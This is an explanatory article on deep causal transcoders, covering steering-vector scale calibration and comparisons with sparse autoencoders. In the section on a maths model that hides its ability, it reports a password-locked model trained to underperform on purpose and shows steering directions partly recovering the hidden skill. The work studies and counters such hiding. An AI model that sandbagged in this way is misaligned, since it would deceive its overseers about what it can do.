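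Transcoders need many latents to cover several layers. The public Qwen-3 transcoders use about 1.6 million latents to cover ten layers, and they still leave out attention. Mack's DCTs cover a span of ten layers, including the attention sublayers, with 512 units.

A transcoder latent belongs to a known MLP, whereas a DCT unit shows only that something between layers 10 and 20 turned one direction into another. It should be possible to narrow this down after training by adding the unit's input direction at layer 10 and checking at which layer the response along its output direction first appears, since a forward pass through the slice already computes every layer in between.

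## Choosing the scale

Once the layers are chosen, two problems of scale remain. Activations are larger in some layers than in others, which matters for any dictionary that covers several layers, such as a set of ReSAEs trained on affine residuals. Measuring a response map also requires choosing $R$, the length of the vector added at the source. The two problems are connected because adding a vector of a given length changes larger activations proportionally less.

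### Activations grow with depth

In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL and measured the norm (length) of the residual stream at every layer. Between layers 5 and 41, it grew by about 4.5% per layer. Over 36 layers, this multiplies the norm by 4.9 and the squared norm by 24. The pattern is common, but in very small models such as GPT-2 Small the norm grew even faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it fell.

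Their preferred explanation is LayerNorm, which rescales each sublayer's input to a standard size. To erase a feature, a sublayer would have to write its exact negative, but the rescaled input doesn't contain the feature's original size. Writing new features slightly larger is easier, and makes the old ones matter less. At 4.5% growth per layer, a feature that later layers leave alone loses half its share of the stream's length in about 16 layers. The first token in a text and padding tokens have irregular growth curves, which fits this account. These tokens can't attend to others, so their activations hardly vary, and a sublayer could learn exactly how much to subtract.

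Since LayerNorm removes the size of the input, a larger stream cannot by itself cause larger updates. The growth has to come from the weights, or from some property of the input that rescaling doesn't change. The evidence favours the weights. The matrices that carry information through the attention heads grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and MLPs in layers 30 to 43 produce exponentially growing outputs even for random inputs of a standard size. But random inputs activate about four times as many neurons as real ones, so they are a poor substitute, and Heimersheim and Turner don't claim to understand the full mechanism.

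Their measurements also show that amplification is a problem for plain differences. An update at right angles to the stream has to be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, because $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$, while an update in the same direction only has to be 4.5% as long. In GPT2-XL, the sublayer outputs were much too short to explain the growth if their directions were unrelated to the stream's. The updates must therefore partly amplify what is already in the stream, or at least its largest components, so a dictionary trained on plain differences would relearn some old features.

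### Giving each layer its weight

Suppose a single loss sums the squared errors at layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, and the dictionary misses the same share of the vectors' squared length at both. Layer 41 then contributes 24 times as much to the loss as layer 5. Halving the error at layer 5 would lower the total by 2%, the same as reducing the error at layer 41 by about 2%. Training would therefore favour layer 41 almost regardless of what layer 5 contains.

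An L1 sparsity penalty adds to the imbalance. With $\lambda = 1$, the shrinkage formula subtracts 0.5 from every active latent. A feature of strength 0.4 at the early layer therefore gets an activation of zero, while the same feature at 4.9 times that strength gets 1.46.

ReSAE has a simple remedy. Poduval and colleagues divide the residual at each chosen layer by its root mean square,

$$\sigma_m = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 / d\right] + \varepsilon},$$

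where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The SAE trains on $r^{(m)}/\sigma_m$, and its output is multiplied by $\sigma_m$ before the affine prediction is added back. If two layers have root mean squares of 0.5 and 5, missing 20% of each costs 0.05 and 5 before the division, and 0.2 each after it.

This division probably matters less for ReSAEs than the example suggests. The SAEs train separately, so no layer can outweigh another, and BatchTopK has no penalty on activation size. The main benefit is probably that one learning rate suits every layer. The division also doesn't remove differences in residual length between tokens. If the SAE misses the same share of each residual, a token whose residual is three times the typical length still contributes about nine times as much to the loss as a typical token.

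Weighting matters more for crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, because a single latent can write to several layers and its training depends on all their errors together. Dividing each layer's target by its root mean square would make equal relative errors count equally in the loss. Lawson and colleagues similarly rescaled activations to a standard size for their multi-layer SAE. But a 10% error might damage the model's predictions much more at one layer than at another. One could instead weight each layer by how much a small error there raises cross-entropy, although that would take more computation.

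### When a push is too small or too large

Linear and quadratic DCTs can be trained without choosing $R$, because changing it multiplies the derivatives they fit by a constant, and the units' strengths scale to compensate. A value of $R$ is necessary for training exponential DCTs and for steering with the vectors after training any DCT.

For a unit vector $v$, the response map begins

$$\Delta(Rv) = R\,Jv + \tfrac{1}{2}R^2\, T^{(2)}(\cdot, v, v) + \dots,$$

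where $J$ is the Jacobian and $T^{(2)}$ the Hessian tensor. Halving $R$ halves the size of the second term relative to the first. At a very small $R$ only the Jacobian is left, so an exponential DCT mixes overlapping features just as a linear one does.

At a very large $R$, high-order derivatives dominate the DCT loss, and Mack expects them to be noisy. The push also dominates its own response, so every direction produces a response of roughly the same length, and that length no longer indicates which directions matter in the model.

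In practice the text breaks down well before that. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), a four-day project by two self-described beginners, tried a range of values of $R$ with Mack and Turner's earlier search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the steered text was comprehensible. Coherence started to drop at $R = 0.55$, and beyond about 0.9 most of the output was nonsense. The pair thought the most interesting behaviour was at around 0.7 to 0.75. If that is typical, the useful values of $R$ span less than a factor of two.

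The pair also suggest choosing $R$ automatically, by maximizing the average similarity between completions from different vectors. This average peaked at about the same $R$. The result is hard to interpret, because with almost no steering the completions should be nearly identical, so the similarity should be highest at the smallest $R$. Yet they report a sharp drop on both sides of the peak. The coherence scores are easier to interpret, though they too come from one small model and one pair of layers.

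Some evidence suggests that a small $R$ is not so bad. *Power Steering* uses the top right singular vectors of the Jacobian between two layers, which Mack and Turner's search would also find as $R$ approaches zero. On Qwen3-14B, with source layer 7 and target layer 32, it compared twelve of these vectors with twelve from the search, using test questions such as whether the model consented to being updated. The best vector from each set shifted the answers about equally well, and the two sets were much more similar to each other than random vectors would be.

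So finding a useful steering vector doesn't require nonlinear effects. Mack wants them because they help separate overlapping features, which steering may not need, since a blend of two features may also steer well. The comparison also didn't include an exponential DCT, the method that depends on nonlinear effects.

### The calibration procedure

Mack's aim is an $R$ at which the nonlinear part of the response is substantial but has not taken over. The reasoning draws on theories of superposition, in which a network takes a dot product with a feature's direction and then applies a nonlinear gate to remove interference from other features. If meaningful computation happens at that gate, a push should be large enough to reach it. The procedure has four steps:

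1. Draw random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1.
2. Compute the linear prediction $Jv_j$ for each.
3. Add each $Rv_j$ at the source, and measure how far the true responses are from the predictions:

$$E(R) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta(Rv_j) - R\,Jv_j \rVert^2.$$

4. Adjust $R$ until $E(R) = \lambda$, where Mack sets $\lambda = 0.5$.

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty. When $R$ is small, the largest missing term is proportional to $R^2$, so the squared gap grows as $R^4$.

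As written, the formula depends on the units of the activations. Imagine a second model that is identical to the first except that its residual stream is four times as large everywhere. The rescaling in each sublayer hides the difference, so the models can behave identically, and the equivalent push in the second is four times as long. Here are some invented figures, keeping only the $R^2$ term:

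| Model | $R$ | Squared gap $E(R)$ | Squared linear prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four times as large | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Four times as large | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 |

The squared gap reaches 0.5 at $R = 2$ in the original model and at $R = 4$ in the enlarged one, where the equivalent push would be 8. This matters in practice because norms grow with depth, so moving the slice deeper into a model has the same effect to some extent. The calibrated $R$ also depends on the number of random vectors. Using sixteen times as many makes the sum sixteen times as large and halves the calibrated $R$.

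Dividing by the squared size of the linear prediction removes both problems:

$$\tilde E(R) = \frac{\sum_j \lVert \Delta(Rv_j) - R\,Jv_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert R\,Jv_j \rVert^2}.$$

This ratio has no units and grows as $R^2$ when $R$ is small. Mack reports that $\lambda = 0.5$ works across several models, even ones of different depths, as long as the layer gap is ten. That would be a surprising coincidence if 0.5 depended on units, but it is easier to understand if 0.5 is a ratio.

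Finding the $R$ that gives a ratio of 0.5 takes only a few steps. In the original model, $R = 1$ gives a ratio of 0.125. Because the ratio grows as $R^2$, the next guess is $\sqrt{0.5/0.125} = 2$. If higher-order terms make the measured ratio 0.6 at that scale, the following guess is $2\sqrt{0.5/0.6} \approx 1.83$. At a ratio of 0.5, the nonlinear part is about 71% as long as the linear prediction, so it is much more than a small correction. The exact target isn't critical, since doubling it raises $R$ by only 41%.

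The ratio has its own weakness, as the French example shows. From $a = 0$, a push of $(R, 0)$ gives a response of $(1.5R, \max(0, R-1))$, and the linear prediction is $(1.5R, 0)$. The squared gap is 0 up to $R = 1$ and reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 1.71$, reasonably close to the threshold for "reply in French". The ratio is $(R-1)^2 / (2.25R^2)$, which approaches 0.44 as $R$ grows and never reaches 0.5. The search would fail because the linear term includes the push itself, carried forward and amplified, no matter how little the slice computes from it. With many random directions in a real model, the search may rarely fail outright, but the calibrated $R$ will still depend on how much of the push reaches the target.

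### Activation plateaus

In that example, a push shorter than 1 has no effect on "reply in French". In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel described something similar in real models, where small perturbations of an activation do little until they reach a threshold. They used the term "activation plateaus", and later work uses "stable regions". Mack mentions that their work might help improve the calibration.

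Suppose the response along some direction has a slope of 0.1 up to $R = 1$, the edge of the plateau, and a slope of 1 beyond it. The linear prediction is $0.1R$, and beyond the plateau the response exceeds it by $0.9(R - 1)$. The ratio of the squared gap to the squared prediction reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 1.09$, just past the edge, while the squared gap alone reaches 0.5 at $R \approx 1.79$. So the ratio works well when the slice has cancelled most of the push, because even a modest nonlinear effect is then large compared with the linear one.

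Plateaus can end at different distances in different directions, so a single $R$ may not suit them all. A DCT trained at $R = 1.09$ doesn't capture what happens beyond a threshold at 3, and the same $R$ is already far past a threshold at 0.3. The threshold can also depend on the starting activation, so averaging over tokens and prompts makes it harder to locate.

Plateaus are also a problem for Jacobian methods. The slope at the centre of a plateau may reveal very little about what happens outside it, and two directions with equally shallow slopes could have very different effects after a large push. The vectors in *Power Steering* nevertheless worked at large scales, so the slopes must have carried some information about the effects of large pushes, at least for those models and prompts.

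### Whether one value of $R$ is enough

Mack assumes that nonlinearity sets in at about the same scale for every important direction, and estimates that scale from random directions, which could be quite misleading. Suppose a slice has 4,096 orthogonal features, each with a quadratic response, plus a linear response that is equally strong in every direction. A random push spreads over all the features, so the squared length of its quadratic response is on average only about $3/4096$ of what an equally large push along a single feature would give. Reaching the same ratio of quadratic to linear response then takes an $R$ about 37 times as large, so the calibrated value would be much too large for the features.

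The calibrated values often work, so real models presumably don't behave like this. LayerNorm may be one reason. Adding a vector of length $R$ at right angles to a stream of length $N$ changes the stream's length to $\sqrt{N^2 + R^2}$, which alters how LayerNorm rescales the next sublayer's input. The effect is the same for random directions and features, so the calibration could partly be measuring the size of $R$ relative to $N$.

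If so, a fixed fraction of the stream's norm might do nearly as well. *Power Steering* adopted such a rule after a fixed scale of 10 failed on Qwen3-8B, where the norms of the MLP outputs range from 5–15 in early layers to 100–700 in late ones. At that scale, vectors added at early layers produced incoherent text, and vectors added at late layers had little effect. Setting the length to 0.35 times the norm of the residual stream fixed both problems. A vector of that length, at right angles to the stream, turns it by about 19 degrees and lengthens it by 6%. This rule takes less compute than Mack's calibration because it needs only the norm at the source, but it doesn't account for how the slice responds to the added vector.

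Neither rule adjusts $R$ for individual vectors, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* trained 128 vectors at a common $R$ and then scaled each one it used by a separate factor. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, adding a large multiple of a vector often left the model without a clear answer, usually more so in one direction than in the opposite one. Vectors obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts never had this effect at the scales tested, from $-25$ to 25. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the contrast vectors were added at layer 22 and the others at layer 7. If the norm grows with depth in this model as well, the same scale was a smaller change relative to the norm at layer 22.

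The right scale can also vary with the prompt. *Power Steering* found two vectors that made a small base model much better at one type of arithmetic question. On harder word problems, the same vectors lowered accuracy from 79% to 68% with one and 54% with the other. The cause may be a scale tuned on the first type of question, but the vectors themselves could also be unsuited to the harder problems.

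Using the same $R$ for training and steering is a further assumption. On one model, Mack found that the calibrated value was about four times too small for steering. Small changes to $\lambda$ would not have fixed this, because a fourfold increase in $R$ would mean aiming for a ratio of 8 instead of 0.5 if the $R^2$ rule held that far. The Jacobian vectors are a more extreme case. They correspond to training with an $R$ close to zero but steer well at ordinary scales, so a direction can evidently be useful at a scale very different from the one used to find it.

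The remaining option is to choose $R$ again for steering. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) compares a method for controlling several attributes at once with baselines that include DCTs. For its own method and the baselines, it uses a binary search to find the size of the push that steers most effectively with the least distribution shift. This search works directly on behaviour, so it requires knowing which behaviour to look for, whereas DCTs are appealing because they don't require knowing this in advance. A compromise would be to train at a single $R$ and then compute $\tilde E(R)$ separately for each learned input direction. This would give each unit its own steering scale but require a few extra runs of the slice.

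## Whether the learned features are interpretable

A trained DCT consists of pairs of directions that together approximate the response map of a slice. Nothing in the training objective requires that a person can name them. "Interpretable" can mean three different things here:

1. The inputs on which the feature is active share a property.
2. Adding the input direction produces a consistent behaviour on new prompts.
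3. Removing the output direction removes that behaviour.

Researchers use the first test when they label SAE latents from the passages that activate them most strongly, and most automated scores for SAEs and transcoders are also based on it. The evidence on DCTs comes from the second test and, to a lesser extent, the third.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose the stream in the French example has a third coordinate, $c$, which is zero on all ordinary text, and the slice computes "reply in French" as $\max(0, a + c - 1)$. Starting from zero, adding 2 to either $a$ or $c$ gives a value of 1, so adding either direction produces the behaviour. But only $a$ is active on ordinary text, so removing the $c$ direction there changes nothing, even when $a = 2$.

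SAE latents that activate on a clear pattern in the text often have little meaningful effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates. A latent is rarely both, and the two kinds tend to appear at different layers. One latent that was active on tokens such as "primary" had a high input score of 0.82, but steering with it had no meaningful effect. At high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if completing "primary school".

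A latent can activate on inputs with one clear meaning and promote words with another. *From Input to Output* (2026) examined 215 SAE latents with well-supported descriptions of both the inputs that activate them and the words they promote. One latent was active on currency terms and promoted "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Another was active on text about eligibility for programmes and promoted "apply" and "file". For a third, both descriptions concerned masonry. A label based only on inputs would accurately describe what activates the currency latent, but would be a poor guide to steering with it.

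*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering with an SAE feature generally affects many concepts, so even if a feature correlates cleanly with one concept, steering with it may also change others.

### How well DCT directions generalise

Mack's main experiment compared DCTs with different types of unit on the standard slice of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, from layer 10 to layer 20. Mack trained each DCT with 512 units on between 2 and 16 prompts, and repeated the comparison on ten random shuffles of the data. The test behaviour was refusal. For each DCT, Mack picked the best input direction on 32 prompts and scored it on 100 held-out ones. Exponential units generalised best at every sample size, followed by quadratic units, the 32-row projected version of linear units, and exact linear units.

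This ranking compares only the best direction from each DCT, and some DCTs had more candidates than others. Linear and quadratic fits leave the sign of a direction undetermined, so Mack gave those DCTs 256 directions and their negatives. In the projected version, only 32 of the 256 directions are informative, because a matrix with 32 rows has at most 32 nonzero singular values. Its best direction was therefore chosen from 64 informative candidates, compared with 512 for the exponential DCT, which may explain part of the exponential DCT's lead. The projected version still came fairly close, and Mack suggests trying it first when looking for one prominent behaviour.

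The score is the difference between two next-token logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), so a vector could raise it without changing the rest of the answer. Mack calls it an imperfect proxy and didn't score fluency, but had the impression that the best vectors left fluency intact. The scores of exponential DCTs seemed to fall beyond 12 training prompts, but the error bars were wide, and flaws in the measure could also explain the drop.

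An earlier informal check is consistent with the low ranking of exact linear units. Mack tried the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian of the original search objective on a 1.8-billion-parameter model and found nothing interesting at any scale. The failure may be specific to the small model or to the single prompt, because when the objective is the total squared change, these eigenvectors are very similar to the Jacobian vectors that steered a larger model well in *Power Steering*.

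### A music theory feature

In one qualitative example, Mack trained a DCT on a single prompt in Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. Adding one of the DCT's input directions made the model treat requests on unrelated subjects as questions about music theory. The model invented musical meanings for ordinary words and explained them quite convincingly. The effect also appeared on a request about a different subject from the training prompt, as the second test requires.

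Mack describes the example as cherry-picked, and two completions don't show whether the direction represents "music theory", "music", or a general tendency to reinterpret words. It would be easy and very helpful to check whether the direction is active on real texts about music theory.

The earlier search has the same selection problem. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one prompt. Most only led the model to rephrase its usual answer, and the paper focuses on four interesting ones. That is reasonable for finding surprising behaviours, but it does not establish what share of the directions are interpretable. Mack does not report a blind test, which would mix DCT directions with random ones of the same length, ask judges to describe each from half of its outputs, and check whether other judges could use the descriptions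 to identify the remaining outputs.

### A maths model that hides its ability

A second experiment depends much less on how people interpret the outputs. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained a version of Deepseek-Math-7B to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 3% on a set of maths problems without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained an exponential DCT on eight of these problems, using the standard settings, and used 32 others to choose the best direction. Adding that direction raised accuracy without the password to 23% on 100 test problems, recovering 20 of the 62 percentage points lost.

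With 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 32%, so the improvement is clearly real. It is also hard to get by accident, because a vector that merely disrupts the model would not make it solve more problems. This is the best evidence that DCT directions can produce a useful and specific behaviour on new prompts. However, choosing the direction required 32 problems with known answers, and the accuracy doesn't show what the direction represents. It might be the password or something broader, such as careful working. One test would be to add the password to a prompt and measure whether the activations at layer 10 move along the direction.

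### An independent test

Only one independent evaluation of DCTs appears to exist as of October 2026, and it used them as a baseline. *Beyond Linear Steering* tested control over six conversational tones and ten debating styles in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each tone or style, the researchers chose the DCT vector, out of 256, that most increased a classifier's probability for it. To steer towards several at once, they averaged the vectors. DCTs did better than no steering in every case. They did worse than the paper's own method, which uses the gradients of a trained classifier, except for one tie when steering towards three tones at once.

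This is mild support for the second test, since vectors trained without labels matched styles that someone else had chosen. But with 256 vectors to choose from, some would probably have a positive effect by luck. The researchers also trained the DCTs on the last five layers of each model rather than on a ten-layer slice starting about a third of the way up, so the comparison may understate what DCTs can do. The comparison did not include the first or third test.

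### More than 800 directions for writing code

In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) reported more than 800 orthogonal directions for writing code. If features corresponded one to one with concepts, each concept would have only one direction. They started with a vector from Mack and Turner's search that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. They then trained a second vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same average activation at layer 16, and repeated this, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

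The model has 2,048 dimensions, and the procedure produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in languages such as JavaScript, and the effect generalised across prompts. The original vector had length 7, while the new ones needed a length of about 20. When the researchers shortened some of them to 7, the model answered as it would have without steering.

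Perhaps there is only one coding direction $d$, and each vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines between $d$ and a set of orthogonal vectors can't add up to more than 1. If 800 vectors all have the same cosine with $d$, that cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$, so a vector of length 20 has a component of at most 0.71 along $d$. A vector of length 0.71 in the direction of $d$ should then be enough to make the model write code, and so should about one in 18 random vectors of length 20. Both predictions would be easy to check.

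The results of averaging are evidence against this explanation. The mean of several such vectors keeps the whole push along $d$ while everything else shrinks, so under this explanation it should still produce code. But the mean of the first 20 did not, the mean of the first three produced a different behaviour, and the mean of the first two produced code only sometimes. Multiplying the mean of $n$ vectors by $\sqrt{n}$, which restores its length to about 20, made it produce code again.

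A pooled response would fit these results better. Suppose the vectors span a subspace in which the effect depends only on the squared length of the push:

| Vector added | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One coding vector | 20 | 400 |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 49 |
| Mean of 20 vectors | 4.5 | 20 |
| Mean of 20 vectors, times $\sqrt{20}$ | 20 | 400 |

The pattern matches if code requires an effect of around 200, although the original vector works at length 7, so it must have some additional advantage. If there were instead 800 separate features with their own thresholds, the last row would be hard to explain, because the rescaled mean has a component of only 4.5 along each vector, less than the 7 that was too little for single vectors.

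In a pooled response, any rotated set of 800 orthogonal vectors would work equally well, so 800 would be the dimension of a subspace rather than a count of features. Quadratic DCTs have the same ambiguity when several input directions write to one output direction. Under the quadratic form, subtracting a vector should also work as well as adding it, which would be another simple check.

### Three readings of the multiplicity

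DCTs also find many directions for one behaviour. According to Mack, DCTs trained on ten or more prompts are good at finding a group of vectors for the most salient concept in the data. In one exponential DCT trained on eight prompts from the main experiment, 240 of the 512 input directions scored above an arbitrary threshold. The average absolute cosine between pairs of these directions was 0.36, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, but they did not all lie close to a much smaller subspace.

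Mack then combined the 240 directions in two ways, by taking their mean and by taking their top singular vector, and compared the results with single directions:

| Intervention | Average single direction | Best single direction | Mean | Top singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding input directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Removing input directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Removing output directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

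Higher scores mean a stronger effect. The table has no score for the unmodified model, so a negative number could still be an improvement. Combining the directions gave better results than any single one when Mack removed them, but not when Mack added them.

The 240 directions probably aren't just noisy copies of one feature. Suppose each were a common direction plus independent noise. A typical cosine of 0.36 between two copies would then mean that each has a cosine of 0.6 with the common direction. The mean of all 240 would have a cosine of 0.996 with it, and would push about 1.7 times as far along it as a typical copy of the same length. If the score increases with that push, no single copy should beat the mean by much. The mean did beat the average single direction, but it fell well short of the best, and luck probably explains only some of that gap, even though the best score, 14.19,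 is the highest of 240.

Removing a feature depends much more on having the right direction than adding it does. If the stream contains the common feature, removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with it takes away only $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the feature's strength, while removing the mean takes away 99%. Adding the direction with a cosine of 0.6 still delivers 60% of the push. This would explain why averaging helped so much with removal. Mack hypothesizes that the model normally uses one primary direction, and that many secondary directions can produce the same behaviour when added.

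The directions could instead be finer features, each standing for a slightly different version of the concept, as happens in SAEs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five latents for coffee in a single SAE, and an earlier case where one "San Francisco" latent in a small SAE became eleven in a much larger one. If the coffee latents are real refinements, some phrases should activate only one of them. Mack proposes a similar test for DCTs: whether the vectors differ in ways a person can interpret. Mack's impression was that their outputs resembled repeated samples from one model, with slight variations, which counts against finer features. Differences in programming language might account for a handful of the coding vectors, but hardly for 800.

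The remaining possibility is that the directions are truly redundant, with no difference in meaning. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest why a model might have such directions. In superposition, a common feature has to combine with many others, so having several versions of it would let the model use whichever interferes least. If so, common features should have more directions than rare ones. At first, coding seemed to have more good copies than "speak as an alien species" or "write a science problem", judging by how closely the next-token probabilities matched those under the original vector. But the outputs themselves later suggested that the alien and science behaviours also have around 800 vectors each, which leaves the prediction without support. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also doubt that coding would need as many as 800.

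Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that redundancy among steering vectors is unavoidable. If the Jacobian from a layer to the output sends some directions to zero, adding any of those directions to a steering vector does not change its first-order effect. Across two models and five traits, such as politeness, adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to the steering vector made little difference. The average standardised effect was 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other, where 0.2 counts as small. Because this test keeps the original vector, it does not show that another direction could replace it.

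They also compared vectors from two extraction methods and found similar behaviour, although the cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This would be stronger evidence if both vectors clearly steered the model, because two vectors that have no effect also behave alike. The linear argument also can't explain the coding vectors, because it implies that they share an effective component, which averaging would have preserved.

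The results of adding and removing directions best fit a mixture of a shared component that the model normally uses and other directions that matter mainly when someone adds them. As a sharper test, Mack suggests replacing a group of similar directions with their average and measuring how much worse the DCT fits the Hessian. A large increase in error would rule out the possibility that the directions are noisy copies of one another.

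### Directions the model never uses

The most serious objection is that a direction may have an effect when added to the activations but play no part in the model's ordinary computation, like the coordinate $c$ in the French example. DCT training can't exclude such directions, because the response map measures the effect of a perturbation whether or not any text would cause that perturbation.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner consider whether their coding vectors are simply adversarial. The vectors' unusual lengths suggest they are, although the procedure didn't penalise length, so shorter solutions may exist. As evidence against it, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner cite generalisation across prompts and an apparent difference in the number of vectors between behaviours. The later look at the outputs did not support that difference, and generalisation isn't decisive either, because the $c$ direction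 also works from every starting point.

Mack accepts unused directions on purpose, because the goal is to find out what a model could be made to do, including behaviours that never appear in the available data. SAE training does not reward learning a feature that is never active in the training set, such as one for a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger. The objection is much more serious if the aim is to explain what a slice of layers does on ordinary text, because the first test is then essential. The low scores for removing output directions are another concern. Mack suspects that these directions may capture side effects of the behaviour instead of the feature that controls it.

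Goldman-Wetzler and Turner propose a direct test in which the model writes a lot of code and researchers check whether any of the vectors are strongly present in the residual stream. The result needs a baseline, because 800 orthogonal directions in a 2,048-dimensional space capture, on average, 39% of the squared length of even a random vector. Other text would provide that baseline, since a direction that the model uses for coding should be consistently more active on code.

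## Comparison with sparse autoencoders

For an SAE latent, the check for activity on ordinary text comes with the method, because the encoder gives an activation on every token. For a DCT direction it is an extra experiment. Most of the other practical differences also come from what each method reconstructs:

| | SAE on one layer | ReSAE | Transcoder | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change it decomposes | None | Affine residual | Update function of one MLP | Response map of a slice |
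| What it reconstructs | The layer's activations | The part an affine map misses | The MLP's output, from its input | The average effect of an added vector |
| Training data | Hundreds of millions of tokens | The same, plus 500,000 tokens for the map | About the same as an SAE | 1 to 16 prompts |
| Compute for a 7-billion-parameter model | Hours on one GPU | Hours per layer | Hours per MLP | About 30 seconds for one prompt |
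| Number of features | Tens of thousands to millions | 65,536 per layer | As many as an SAE | 512, and at most one per dimension |
| Activity on ordinary text | Given by the encoder | Given by the encoder, from two layers | Given by the encoder | A dot product with no threshold |
| Left unexplained | The rest of the activation | The rest of the residual, and what the map absorbed | The rest of the update, and attention | An unmeasured share of the response |

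### Cost and number of features

Training an SAE appears to take far more compute than the DCT. Mack's DCT produced 512 directions from a single prompt in 30 seconds on one H100. Poduval and colleagues trained each SAE of 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 dimensions, an SAE of that size would have about 540 million weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in total. Running the model's first ten layers over the same text adds about $2 \times 10^{18}$. An H100 at half its peak speed would need about two hours for both, 240 times as long as the DCT.

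Per direction, though, the two methods take a similar amount of time. The sparse autoencoder takes two hours for 65,536 latents, or 0.11 seconds each, and the DCT takes 30 seconds for 512 directions, or 0.06 seconds each. The DCT is faster overall mainly because it finds few directions, only those that matter for one prompt. For broader coverage, one could run 240 DCTs in two hours, each on a different prompt. This would give about 123,000 directions, but many would be repeats, since nearly half the directions in one of Mack's DCTs produced the same behaviour.

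Cross-layer transcoders are in a different price range. Barez and colleagues give about 3,844 H100-hours for a set covering Gemma 2 9B, which is more than five months on a single GPU. They also give a formula for the number of weights. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ dimensions, and $e$ times as many latents per layer as dimensions, it is

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L).$$

With 42 layers, 3,584 dimensions and $e = 32$, this comes to about 390 billion weights, over forty times as many as the model has.

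### Reading a feature off ordinary text

One can take the dot product of a DCT's input direction with any activation, but it is hard to say what value counts as active. An SAE learns a bias or threshold that removes much of the interference from other features, and a DCT has no equivalent. The earlier estimate put false readings at around 3 when a thousand other features are active, so a raw reading of 3 would be very weak evidence that the feature is present.

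A researcher could set a threshold by hand after measuring the dot product on a large sample of text and looking for unusually high values. Mack would use this to flag activations during deployment that resemble a learned perturbation. This would require a broad sample of text, but only to calibrate the threshold, since DCT training doesn't need one.

### What is left unexplained

Everyone who trains an SAE can report how much it misses, and the amount depends on the layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They start from a rule that earlier researchers had fitted at one layer of GPT-4:

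$$L(n, k) = A(k)\, n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error, $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, and $k$ is the number active per token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for instance, making the dictionary 64 times as wide would still leave 66% of that term. The second term remains however wide the dictionary is.

The exponent, which describes how fast an SAE's error falls as its width grows, varies with the shape of the activations at each layer. Activations may lie near a curved surface rather than filling the space evenly, and a few straight directions approximate a curved surface badly. In a controlled test on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell with width, and the curvature governed how much error remained at the largest width. The evidence that error levels off above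 zero in real models is weaker, because only a few layers have SAEs of enough different widths to estimate such a floor.

Transcoders also write sparse sums of directions, so curvature may limit them too, but Zaher and colleagues did not test them. The concern for DCTs is slightly different, because adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line. If ordinary activations lie on a curved surface, a large enough vector will usually move the activation off it, and the model's response may then have little to do with how it processes ordinary inputs.

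A more basic gap in the evidence on DCTs is that Mack does not report how much of the response 512 units explain, so there is no counterpart to explained variance. Testing on random vectors would not help much, because they hardly activate any unit. A better test set would be vectors with known effects that were held out from training, such as SAE decoder directions or differences between contrasting prompts.

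### Transcoders against SAEs

Transcoders and SAEs are similar enough to compare directly, and Dunefsky and colleagues published the first comparison along with the method. They took 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input. They shuffled the latents together, looked at the passages that activated each one most, and recorded whether they saw a pattern, without knowing whether the latent came from the transcoder or the SAE.

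| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three out of fifty could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in the SAE's favour to 22 in the transcoder's. The researchers reasonably conclude only that the two are about equally interpretable.

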